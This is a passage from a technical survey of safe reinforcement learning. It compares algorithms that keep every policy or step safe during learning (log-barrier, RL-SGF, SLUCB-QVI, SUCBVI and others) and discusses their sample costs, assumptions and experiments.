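Ni and Kamgarpour applied LB-SGD to CMDPs with discounted costs and no fixed horizon. The learner starts with a strictly safe policy, which has to come from outside knowledge, and repeats four steps:

1. It runs the current policy $n$ times and cuts each run off after $H$ steps.
2. It averages the results to estimate the policy's cost and the gradients of reward and cost.
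3. It subtracts a margin of error from the estimated gap and adds one to the estimated slope of the cost.
4. It takes a step of the size given above, or stops if the estimated barrier gradient is shorter than $\eta/2$.

All $n$ runs follow the same policy, so if every policy is safe, every episode is safe. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that over $T$ updates with $m$ constraints, every gap stays above a fixed multiple of $\eta$ with probability at least $1-mT\delta$. The reward guarantee applies to the last policy, so the user doesn't have to store a mixture of policies.

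To come within about $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, the learner needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-6}$ samples, up to logarithmic factors. The loss from the barrier is proportional to $\eta$, so $\eta$ has to be of order $\varepsilon$. The policy's gap $g$ to the safety limit may then shrink to order $\varepsilon$. At that distance, an error $e$ in estimating $g$ changes the weight on safety by about $\eta e/g^2$, which is of order $e/\varepsilon$. The gradient has to be accurate to order $\varepsilon$, so the estimate of $g$ has to be accurate to order $\varepsilon^2$. The error of an average over $n$ runs shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, so each update takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ runs, and the proof allows for about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ updates.

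For the cart with $\eta=0.04$, the gradient is accurate enough near $x=0.4$ only if the error in the gap is below 0.0005. Reducing the standard error to that level takes about 590,000 trips per update. With $\eta=0.004$, each update takes about 6.4 billion trips.

The bound's hidden factors are also large. With one constraint, the bound grows as $(1-\gamma)^{-22}$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. For $\gamma=0.9$, which corresponds to looking about ten steps ahead, that term is $10^{22}$.

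The experiment used far fewer runs. In a grid of 6 by 6 cells, the agent had to reach a rewarded cell while limiting its time in two hazardous areas. LB-SGD used $\eta=0.01$ and 3,000 runs per update. After 4,000 updates, or 12 million runs, its policy was about 0.02 from the limit, while the policy from RPG-PD, a primal-dual method, was still about 0.5 away. But RPG-PD used only 800 runs per update, so the comparison favours LB-SGD. IPO, an earlier log-barrier method, converged faster than LB-SGD after Ni and Kamgarpour tuned its fixed step size by hand.

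They report that estimation errors can occasionally cause any of the three algorithms to produce an unsafe policy. Their remedy is to return to an earlier policy, collect more runs and take a smaller step. The theorem doesn't rule out such failures with 3,000 runs per update, because $\eta^{-4}$ alone is 100 million.

### What the policy class has to provide

The guarantees require four conditions. The mildest is that the action probabilities change smoothly with the parameters, which provides the constant $M$. Softmax policies and Gaussian policies with clipped actions meet this condition.

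Whenever the policy is near the limit, there must also be a change in its parameters that lowers the cost at a rate of at least $\ell$. With several constraints, a single change must lower the costs of all those that are nearly violated. Otherwise the policy can drift extremely close to the limit, and the number of runs per update in the proof rises to order $e^{4/\eta}$, or about $10^{17}$ for $\eta=0.1$.

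This condition can fail even with only one constraint, though Ni and Kamgarpour call it trivial in that case. Suppose the cart's limit is 0.3, the exact cost of the short aisle, and its policy is a softmax. The gap is then $0.2(1-x)$ and the slope is $0.2x(1-x)$. Both go to zero as $x$ approaches 1, so no fixed $\ell$ works. Bounding the parameters solves this.

The third condition, "relaxed Fisher non-degeneracy", requires every parameter change that affects behaviour to affect it by at least $\mu_F$. For the cart's softmax, the relevant measure is $x(1-x)$, which is 0.25 for an even split and about 0.01 for $x=0.99$. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that softmax policies violate the condition as they become deterministic. This is a difficulty because the best safe policy is usually deterministic in almost every state.

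They suggest bounding the parameters here too, but the policy then always gives inferior actions some probability. To reduce that probability to order $\varepsilon$, $\mu_F$ must also be of order $\varepsilon$. The guaranteed reward includes a loss of order $\eta/\mu_F$, so $\eta$ must be of order $\varepsilon^2$. Their sample count, proportional to $\eta^{-6}/\mu_F$, then becomes $\varepsilon^{-13}$. The rate of $\varepsilon^{-6}$ therefore holds only if $\mu_F$ is constant.

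Finally, the policy class has to be rich enough to express the improvements that lead to the best policy. The "transfer error" $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}$ measures how far the class falls short. It is zero for a softmax with a separate parameter for every state and action. Richer neural networks reduce it, but more data doesn't. With one constraint, it causes a loss of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}}/(\ell(1-\gamma)^3)$. For $\gamma=0.9$ and $\ell=1$, even $\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}}=0.01$ gives a loss on the order of 10, the most any policy could earn.

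### The price compared with safety on average

Ni and Kamgarpour compare LB-SGD with C-NPG-PDA, a primal-dual method by Bai and colleagues that aims for a slightly stricter safety limit than the required one. C-NPG-PDA starts with a weight of zero on safety, so its first updates optimize only the reward. Its "zero violation" guarantee applies only to the average cost over all its policies.

C-NPG-PDA needs of order $\varepsilon^{-4}$ runs, so LB-SGD needs $\varepsilon^{-2}$ times as many. Ni and Kamgarpour describe this factor as the price of safe exploration. It has since grown, because Mondal and Aggarwal (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization*, reached $\varepsilon^{-2}$ with PD-ANPG, which matches the lower bound. (Ni and Kamgarpour's table gives $\varepsilon^{-3}$ for this method.)

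| Algorithm | Safety guarantee | Samples | For $\varepsilon=0.1$, with constants set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD-ANPG | Average violation of order $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 100 |
| C-NPG-PDA | Average violation of zero | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ | 10,000 |
| LB-SGD | Every policy safe, with high probability | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ | 1,000,000 |

The comparison isn't entirely fair to LB-SGD, which uses only complete runs that begin at the initial state. PD-ANPG needs a simulator or a reset, because it estimates how much better an action is than the policy's average by running the process twice from the same intermediate state. C-NPG-PDA's procedure for estimating values also takes a simulator as an input, although Bai and colleagues list the algorithm in their table as not needing one.

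Experiments by Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show the trade-offs of each kind of guarantee. Their learner receives only binary judgments, such as which of two responses is more helpful or whether a response is harmless enough, and never observes rewards or costs. To estimate a gradient, it runs slightly altered copies of its policy, which must also be safe.

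The log-barrier method ZO-LBPG keeps both the main policies and their altered copies safe with high probability. It needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-6}$ runs, the same as LB-SGD, but it also needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-8}$ judgments. In a synthetic problem with six states and three constraints, all of its policies were safe. A primal-dual method collected more reward, but 66.6% of its policies broke a constraint.

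In another experiment, ZO-LBPG and the primal-dual method adjusted eight parameters of a small language model, using simulated judges. ZO-LBPG raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74 with no unsafe policy in three runs. The primal-dual method reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its policies were unsafe by the learner's estimates. Each ZO-LBPG run of 300 updates used about 157 million judgments, far more than people could supply.

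### Reaching a goal before a deadline

Ni and Kamgarpour (2024) extend the method to a fixed horizon. With probability at least $\rho$, the agent must reach a goal without entering an unsafe state. As in the six-state example, adding a success-or-failure flag to the state turns the problem into an ordinary CMDP.

With discounting and no deadline, the future looks the same whenever the agent is in a given state, so one rule per state is enough. With a deadline, the best action also depends on the time left. Suppose a robot has two steps to reach its goal. A careful move succeeds half of the time and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. A risky move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise ends in an unsafe state. Being careful first and taking the risk only on the last step succeeds with probability

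$$0.5+0.5\times0.8=0.9 .$$

If the robot has to use the same probability $w$ of a risky move at both steps, its chance of success is $0.75+0.2w-0.15w^2$, which is at most 0.817. This is below $\rho=0.85$, so only a policy that depends on the time step can be safe.

The learner therefore keeps separate parameters $\theta_t$ for each step and uses gradient ascent to maximize the barrier objective $V_r^\theta+\eta\ln(V_g^\theta-\rho)$, where $V_g^\theta$ is the probability of success. It estimates $V_g^\theta$ as the share of its runs that succeed. Because $V_g^\theta$ can't exceed 1, the proof's bound on its slope is smaller than the bound for the reward by a factor of $H$.

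The theorem gives the same rates as the discounted version. With of order $\eta^{-4}$ runs per update, every policy is safe with high probability, and the last one is close to optimal after about $\varepsilon^{-6}$ runs in total. (As printed, the theorem says that the probability of success stays above a multiple of $\eta$. The explanation of the proof makes clear that this should be the gap between that probability and $\rho$.)

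The Fisher condition conflicts with safety here. It requires the agent to have at least some minimum probability of visiting each reachable state at every step, and the flag turns the failed version of each state into a separate state. If $\rho=0.99$, a safe policy reaches any failed state in at most 1% of runs, so $\mu_F$ can be at most about 0.01. Ni and Kamgarpour report no experiments with this version.

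### A second route: RL-SGF

Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep policies safe without a barrier. Their algorithm, RL-SGF, builds the limit into each update. It chooses the change $\Delta$ in the parameters that solves

$$\max_{\Delta}\ \nabla V_r\cdot\Delta-\frac{\|\Delta\|^2}{2h}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla V_c\cdot\Delta+\frac{\|\Delta\|^2}{2h}\le\alpha h\,(b-V_c),$$

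where $\alpha$ and $h$ are settings with $\alpha h<1$. The left side of the constraint is an upper bound on the rise in cost if $h$ is small enough, because the squared term covers any change in slope along the way. An update can therefore use at most a share $\alpha h$ of the gap.

With $h=0.5$, $\alpha=1$ and exact values, the cart moves from $x=0$ to 0.145, then 0.258, then 0.343. Its steps shrink with the gap, and it approaches the best safe policy at $x=0.5$. The log-barrier method with $\eta=0.04$ would stop at 0.4.

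When the constraint binds, the solution is usually

$$\Delta=\frac{h}{1+\lambda}\big(\nabla V_r-\lambda\nabla V_c\big).$$

This has the form of a primal-dual update, but the learner recomputes $\lambda$ from the current gap and gradients. For the cart, $\lambda$ rises from 0.22 at the start to 2 at the limit. A primal-dual learner has to exceed the limit to find this weight.

The real learner replaces the exact values with averages over $N$ episodes. Mestres and colleagues prove that the next policy is safe with probability at least $1-2\delta$ if $N$ exceeds a bound that the learner can calculate from its own estimates. If $N$ is too small, the learner runs the current policy for more episodes and checks again. Each extra check adds to the chance of error, so the learner should divide $\delta$ among the checks, which the proof doesn't do. The required $N$ grows without limit as the gap and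 the step shrink. It also grows with the number of parameters, unlike the number of runs in LB-SGD's bound.

RL-SGF doesn't require the Fisher condition or a small transfer error, but it is only guaranteed to end near a point where no small permitted change in the parameters improves the reward. A much better policy may exist elsewhere.

The experiment was a navigation task with five obstacles and 50 steps per episode. One agent, a point that could move in any direction, was trained with 100 episodes per update. The other, a wheeled robot that had to steer, was trained with 200. The table shows the return (higher is better) and the share of policies that appeared safe during training.

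| Algorithm | Point: return | Point: safe policies | Robot: return | Robot: safe policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primal-dual, initial weight 0 | −52.99 | 26.68% | −60.54 | 2.17% |
| Primal-dual, initial weight 4 | −55.53 | 85.37% | −60.66 | 83.28% |
| CPO | −41.33 | 99.88% | −61.52 | 99.72% |
| RL-SGF | −39.95 | 99.96% | −48.01 | 99.83% |

The robot's random initial parameters usually gave an unsafe policy, but RL-SGF quickly made it safe. In the point experiment, using more episodes per update made learning safer. Fewer than 0.4% of policies were unsafe with 10 episodes per update, and none were unsafe with 400.

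RL-SGF has a clear advantage over the primal-dual method, but it is not clearly safer than CPO. Over five runs of 1,500 updates, the figures for the point correspond to about three unsafe policies for RL-SGF and nine for CPO. Meeting the safety limit is also a weak guarantee against collisions. Without discounting, a policy that meets it avoids collisions with a probability of more than $1-50\beta$, where $\beta$ is a setting in the cost function. For the point, $\beta=0.01$, so the guarantee allows collisions in almost half of the episodes. For the robot, $\beta=0.05$, which makes the bound negative, so it guarantees nothing.

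### Does safety require so many runs?

Ni and Kamgarpour leave open whether the large number of samples comes from safe exploration or from their algorithm and its analysis. For problems with a small table of states, safe exploration can't be the only cause, because DOPE also keeps every episode safe, and its regret of order $\sqrt K$ means that about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ episodes are enough to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

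Part of the difference comes from how the methods use data. DOPE's transition counts are valid whichever policy produced them, so every episode improves all later estimates. LB-SGD and RL-SGF estimate the cost of only the current policy, so they start again after each update, when the remaining gap is smaller and harder to measure. Mestres and colleagues propose reusing episodes from earlier policies, and Ni and Kamgarpour suggest variance reduction and natural gradients.

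In return, these methods store only the policy's parameters and a batch of runs, so they can handle continuous states, where DOPE can't count visits. SOOPER can also handle continuous states, but it has to learn a model of the dynamics.

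## Can every single step be kept safe?

The methods that keep every episode safe limit a policy's expected total cost, so a single step can still be dangerous. Suppose a delivery robot drives along four stretches of corridor with safety costs of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the last being a blind corner it takes at full speed. This policy meets a limit of 2 per episode, because its total cost is 1.2. It would violate a limit of 0.5 per step on the last stretch, even though that limit also allows a total of 2 over the four steps.

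Planning is easier under a limit on each step than under a limit on the total. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang, 2021) points out that the problem is then an ordinary MDP with fewer actions in each state. The planner removes the unsafe actions, and backward induction works again without random choices. In the five-state example, banning any risk of reaching state 4 leaves only action 2 in states 2 and 3. The best remaining policy earns 0.218, or 55% of what the best policy earns when a 50% risk of reaching state 4 is allowed.

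Learning is harder under a step-wise limit, however. When only the expected total is limited, a learner can occasionally try an unknown action and offset the risk with a safe baseline. Under a step-wise limit, it can't take a possibly unsafe action even once in a thousand episodes. If it knows only one safe action and nothing connects that action's cost to the costs of the others, it can never try anything else.

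### Extending the set of safe actions

SLUCB-QVI, the algorithm of Amani and colleagues, avoids violations under three assumptions. Each state has a known safe action, whose cost is also known and is below the limit. The cost of any action is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, with unknown weights. The available actions are "star-convex", meaning that for any action, the learner can also choose any compromise between it and the safe one.

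Driving speed is a simple example. Let speed $x$ range from 0 to 1 and have a cost of $\gamma x$. Standing still is safe, and the step-wise limit is 0.2. The learner knows only that $\gamma$ is at most 1, so at first it can drive at speeds up to 0.2. If the true $\gamma$ is 0.25, speeds up to 0.8 are safe. The learner drives at the highest speed it can certify, observes costs with a standard error of 0.1, and recalculates after every 100 trials with a 99% margin. If its estimates of $\gamma$ happen to be right, its range grows as follows:

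| Trials so far | Highest speed the learner can certify |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.55 |
| 200 | 0.69 |
| 300 | 0.73 |

Each extension also makes the next trials more informative, because a higher speed shows the effect of $\gamma$ more clearly against the noise.

Before each episode, SLUCB-QVI does the same for many features:

1. It estimates the weights of the cost function by regression on the costs it has observed.
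2. It adds a margin of error to each action's predicted cost and keeps the actions that are still within the limit. The known safe action is always among them.
3. It works backwards from the last step to estimate Q-values, using only the actions it has kept. It multiplies the usual exploration bonus by $1+2H/m$, where $m$ is the gap between the limit and the safe action's cost.
4. In each state it takes the remaining action with the highest Q-value.

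The bonus is larger for the same reason as in OptPess-LP, which is that the best safe action may lie outside the set the learner can certify as safe. Amani and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no action exceeds the limit.

Their regret proof contains an error, which Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints*, found and repaired. The proof borrows a result from learning without a safety limit, where a small change in the Q-values changes a state's estimated value only slightly. With a limit, the value also depends on which actions the learner has certified, and a small change in the estimates can remove the best one. Star-convexity limits the damage, because a slightly more cautious version of the lost action is still available. The corrected regret bound is of order

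$$\Big(1+\frac1m\Big)\sqrt{d^3H^4K\,\ln(1/m)},$$

up to other logarithmic factors. The error did not affect the safety guarantee.

In simulations with 5 features, 3 steps and 10,000 episodes, SLUCB-QVI never violated the safety constraint. An algorithm that only subtracted a penalty for costs from its reward violated it, and a larger penalty reduced both its violations and its reward. Amani and colleagues tuned the margin of error by hand, so the theorem doesn't cover these runs.

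Star-convexity fails when there is a gap between the safe choices. Roknilamouki and colleagues give the example of a car at a junction, which can safely wait for oncoming traffic or accelerate ahead of it, but anything in between causes a collision. Their algorithm, NCS-LSVI, begins with small random deviations from the safe action. It assumes that costs are linear, so small deviations in every direction are enough to estimate the weights and predict the cost of a distant action, but the prediction may be wrong if the assumption is. In the speed example, if speeds between 0.2 and 0.6 are unavailable, the learner can certify 0.6 after about 195 trials at 0.2.

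NCS-LSVI never violated its limit in a simulated merging task. But a module Roknilamouki and colleagues had trained beforehand removed every action that would cause a collision, so the algorithm itself only had to learn to stay in its lane.

A randomised version of SLUCB-QVI doesn't need star-convexity, because a random choice between two actions averages their features. But it limits only the expected cost, so with a limit of 0.5, the agent may toss a coin between an action with cost 0 and one with cost 1.

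Similar structure helps in continuous control. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Schiffer and Janson, 2025) studies a one-dimensional linear system with unknown dynamics, whose state must stay in a safe region with high probability. Its algorithm's regret against the best truncated linear controller is of order $\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps. The paper also proves that when the safety limit affects the best controller, learning is faster than it would be without the limit.

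### Safe actions that lead to unsafe states

If every state has a safe action, the agent can never get trapped, but real systems have traps. For example, a car may still be in its lane but already going too fast for the next bend. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) therefore requires the agent to avoid both unsafe actions and states from which a violation is inevitable.

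To find these states, a planner works backwards. With $b_h$ for the limit at step $h$, an action $a$ in state $s$ is safe if

$$c_h(s,a)\le b_h\quad\text{and every possible next state is safe at step }h+1 .$$

A state is safe if it has at least one safe action. Every action at the bend breaks the limit if the car is going fast, so "at the bend, fast" is an unsafe state. Accelerating on the straight may lead there, so it is an unsafe action, although it breaks no limit itself. (Shi and colleagues let the cost depend on the next state too, and require the limit to hold for every possible one.)

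A transition is "possible" if it has any positive probability. Even a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a trap rules out an action, and if every action has such a chance, no safe policy exists.

The learner therefore needs to be given more than a safe action. Shi and colleagues give it a "seed safe subgraph", which consists of a safe policy, all the states it can reach, and the costs along the way. They also give it a list of the possible next states for every action, but not their probabilities. Without this list, the learner might overlook a possible next state and end up in a trap, or include an impossible one and never try the best action.

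They also had to change the linear model. In the linear MDPs of SLUCB-QVI, the transition probabilities have the form

$$P_h(s'|s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i(s,a)\,\mu_{h,i}(s') .$$

All actions share the same $d$ distributions $\mu_{h,i}$ over next states and differ only in the weights $\phi_i$ they give them. If every action gives some weight to every distribution, and one of the distributions includes an unsafe state, every action can lead to that state. This problem arises when actions share features. Giving each state and action a separate feature makes any finite MDP linear, including those with unsafe states that can be avoided. Shi and colleagues' conclusion that no algorithm can avoid unsafe states in a linear MDP is therefore too general.

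A linear mixture model instead uses features of the whole transition:

$$P_h(s'|s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\mu_{h,i}\,\phi_i(s,a,s') .$$

Here the features can all be zero for an impossible transition, whatever the unknown weights $\mu_{h,i}$ are, so actions can share weights without having the same possible next states.

The algorithm, LSVI-NEW, first runs the seed policy for a number of episodes. Before each later episode, it estimates the costs with a margin of error and works backwards to find the actions that are certain to be safe. In each state, it takes the safe action with the highest optimistic value. That value includes extra bonuses for uncertainty about safety at earlier and later steps. Without them, the learner might avoid the best first move forever because the states it leads to aren't yet known to be safe.

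With high probability, every step is safe. The regret bound is of order $H^3\sqrt{d^3K}/\Delta_c$, where $\Delta_c$ is the seed policy's smallest safety margin at any step, minus an allowance for differences between possible next states. The bound assumes a form of star-convexity, and also that similar actions have similar rewards and consequences. The initial phase is so long that, with 10 features, 10 steps, a failure probability of 0.01 and the unspecified constants set to 1, a run needs more than about 2.3 billion episodes to get past it.

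Shi and colleagues also prove that any safe algorithm has regret of at least order $dH\sqrt K$ and at least order $H/\Delta_c^2$. A small margin therefore forces high regret on every safe algorithm, but the $H/\Delta_c^2$ term doesn't grow with $K$. Whether the $\sqrt K$ term also has to depend on the margin remains open.

### What happens without such structure

In a plain table of states, the cost of one state says nothing about the cost of another. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, study this case with a learner that knows no safe action and no list of possible next states. They accept that it will break the limit $b_h$, which is the same at every step, and add up the excess over all steps:

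$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big[c(s_h^k)-b_h\big]_+ .$$

Costs here depend only on the state.

The SUCBVI algorithm is optimistic about safety. It subtracts a margin of error from each state's estimated cost and treats the state as unsafe only if the result is above the limit. For each action, it records the next states observed so far. It then works backwards to find traps and computes an optimistic policy from the remaining actions. If its estimates leave a state with no safe action, it ignores safety there and maximises reward, so a trapped agent does not try to limit the harm.

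Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the total violation is at most

$$\sqrt{ST}+S^2AH^2,\qquad T=HK .$$

The first term comes from underestimated costs. On the $n$th visit to a state that the learner labels safe, the excess is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$, and over all visits to all states these excesses add up to order $\sqrt{ST}$. The second term comes from transitions that the learner hasn't seen before. Each of the $S^2AH$ possible transitions is new only once, and can then cause violations in up to $H$ steps. With 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and a million episodes, the terms are 10,000 and 50,000, out of a possible 10 million.

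If every unsafe state exceeds the limit by at least a fixed amount $g$, the first term falls to $S/g$. The total then grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes, because the learner soon identifies states that are clearly unsafe.

The regret is of order $\sqrt{H^3SAT}$, as the abstract states. The theorem gives a smaller bound, $\sqrt{H^2SAT}$, but the algorithm counts transitions separately for each step, which supports only the larger bound. In experiments, SUCBVI's reward approached that of the best policy with no unsafe step, while OptCMDP-bonus, OptPess and Triple-Q converged to policies with a low expected violation.

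No algorithm with low regret can improve on the growth rate $\sqrt{ST}$. The full version of *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* proves this with a tree-shaped problem. The agent spends the first third of the episode moving to one of $n$ leaves and stays there until the end. A leaf is safe if its cost is at most 0.5. The first leaf has a cost of 0.5 and gives no reward. Each of the others gives a reward of 1 per step but has a cost of $0.5+\Delta$, slightly over the limit. In each of $n-1 $ other versions of the problem, a different rewarding leaf is safe, with a cost of exactly 0.5.

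A learner that always goes to the first leaf never breaks the limit, but it earns nothing in the versions with a safe rewarding leaf. To rule those versions out, it has to visit every rewarding leaf often enough to detect a difference of $\Delta$ in the noisy costs. In the original version, every one of those visits breaks the limit. The proof uses a $\Delta$ just small enough that $K$ episodes are too few to tell the versions apart.

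For two actions, 18 steps and a million episodes, the tree has 64 leaves and $\Delta$ is about 0.0011. The proof gives an expected total violation of at least 405, equivalent to about 350,000 unsafe steps that each exceed the limit by only 0.0011. Catastrophic violations are also unavoidable, because a learner that knows nothing can't be sure that its first action is safe.

A safe baseline wouldn't help with the tree, because the first leaf is safe in every version and so gives the learner no information about the others. A large safety margin wouldn't help either, although it would allow occasional visits to the other leaves if the limit applied to the expected total. The lower bound doesn't apply to SLUCB-QVI because its cost function makes it possible to assess an action's safety before trying it.

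*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to costs that depend on the action and the step. Its algorithm, SVAE, requires only that a safe policy exists. The violation is of order $H\sqrt{SAK}+S^2AH^2$. This raises the first figure in the example from 10,000 to about 71,000.

Zuo and colleagues also show that a step-wise limit can make rewards easier to learn, because it may rule out actions that cause random transitions, which make rewards hard to estimate. If no safe path has more than $B$ random transitions, and the values of the possible next states never differ by more than $D$, transitions contribute at most $BD^2/4$ to the variance of a safe policy's reward. When the rewards of all safe policies are completely predictable, SVAE's regret grows only with powers of $\ln K$. They also prove that the regret must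 depend on how hard it is to find out which actions are unsafe.

| Algorithm | What it knows in advance | Total step-wise violation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLUCB-QVI, corrected | A safe action in every state, linear costs | 0 | $(1+1/m)\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$ |
| LSVI-NEW | A safe subgraph, all possible next states, linear costs | 0 | $H^3\sqrt{d^3K}/\Delta_c$ |
| SUCBVI | That a safe policy exists | $\sqrt{SHK}+S^2AH^2$ | $H^2\sqrt{SAK}$ |
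| SVAE | That a safe policy exists | $H\sqrt{SAK}+S^2AH^2$ | Order $\sqrt K$ at worst |

### Learning from a limited number of failures

The tree is difficult because the learner has to distinguish a cost just above the limit from one just below it. If damage must instead never happen, a single failure proves an action unsafe. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) bases an algorithm on this fact.

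After every step, the agent receives a signal $d$ that is 1 if damage occurred and 0 otherwise. It keeps a "barrier" value $B(s,a)$ for each state and action, which starts at 0, and updates it by

$$B(s,a)\leftarrow B(s,a)+\ln(1-d)+\max_{a'}B(s',a') .$$

Damage makes the logarithm minus infinity, which permanently bars the action. The last term bars an action that leads to a state where every action is already barred, so the barring spreads backwards from the damage to the decisions that made it inevitable. The agent never bars a safe action and doesn't need to estimate transition probabilities.

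Tolerating any damage makes unsafe actions slower to detect. With no tolerance, the agent bars an action at its first failure, which takes 10 trials on average if the action has a 10% risk. If the rule instead allows risks of up to 10%, a single failure doesn't show that an action is over the limit, so the agent needs a statistical test. The test needs up to 224 trials on average to detect an action with a risk just above 10%, if it may wrongly bar at most 1% of the actions with a risk of 5% or less.

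Castellano and colleagues prove that the expected number of samples needed to find all unsafe actions is at most

$$(L+1)\,\frac{SA}{\rho}\,\ln(SA+1),$$

where $\rho$ is the smallest positive transition probability and $L$ is the longest delay before an unsafe action can show its damage. With 10 states, 5 actions, $\rho=0.01$ and $L=2$, that is about 59,000 samples. At most 50 of them cause damage, because each failure bars one of the 50 combinations of state and action.

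The theorem assumes that the learner can sample any state and action, so it requires a simulator. In a real episode, an agent may reach a state where every action is barred and have to take one anyway. It also can't determine when it has found every unsafe action. For example, an action with a 1 in 10,000 risk of damage has a 90% chance of causing none in 1,000 trials.

In their simulations, learning the barrier first helped an agent with a later navigation task, since it had fewer actions left to consider.

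### Budgets that must hold at every moment

Some systems can incur cost up to a budget but must never exceed it, even temporarily. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) gives the example of a car's fuel. Suppose the tank holds 5 units and the car needs 4 for the first stretch and 3 for the second, after which it would refuel with 5. Its net consumption would be only 2, but it runs out of fuel on the second stretch. An "anytime constraint" therefore requires the running total of cost to stay within the budget at every step, with probability one.

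The planner adds the cost so far to the state and keeps only the actions whose highest possible cost fits into the remaining budget. This gives an ordinary MDP, which backward induction can solve and for which at least one optimal policy is deterministic. If costs are nonnegative multiples of 0.1 and the budget is 5, the cost so far can take at most 51 values, so 10 states become at most 510.

With arbitrary costs, the number of possible total costs can double at every step and reach about a million after 20 steps. McMahan and Zhu prove that the general problem is NP-hard, because it includes the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items within a weight limit. With two budgets, even finding a policy that respects both is NP-hard. Rounding the costs makes the problem tractable if the agent may exceed the budget slightly and no single cost is too large.

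The result for learning is weaker. Any ordinary learning algorithm can find the best policy by running on the enlarged problem, and it needs only a reasonable amount of data if there are few possible totals. The guarantee covers only the final policy. The agent can exclude dangerous actions from the start only if it knows the highest possible cost of each action. Otherwise, it learns which actions are dangerous by exceeding the budget.

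If the agent does know these costs, and every state has a zero-cost action, then an allowed action is always available. Any learning algorithm that chooses only allowed actions therefore stays within the budget at every step from the first episode, even if it knows none of the transition probabilities.
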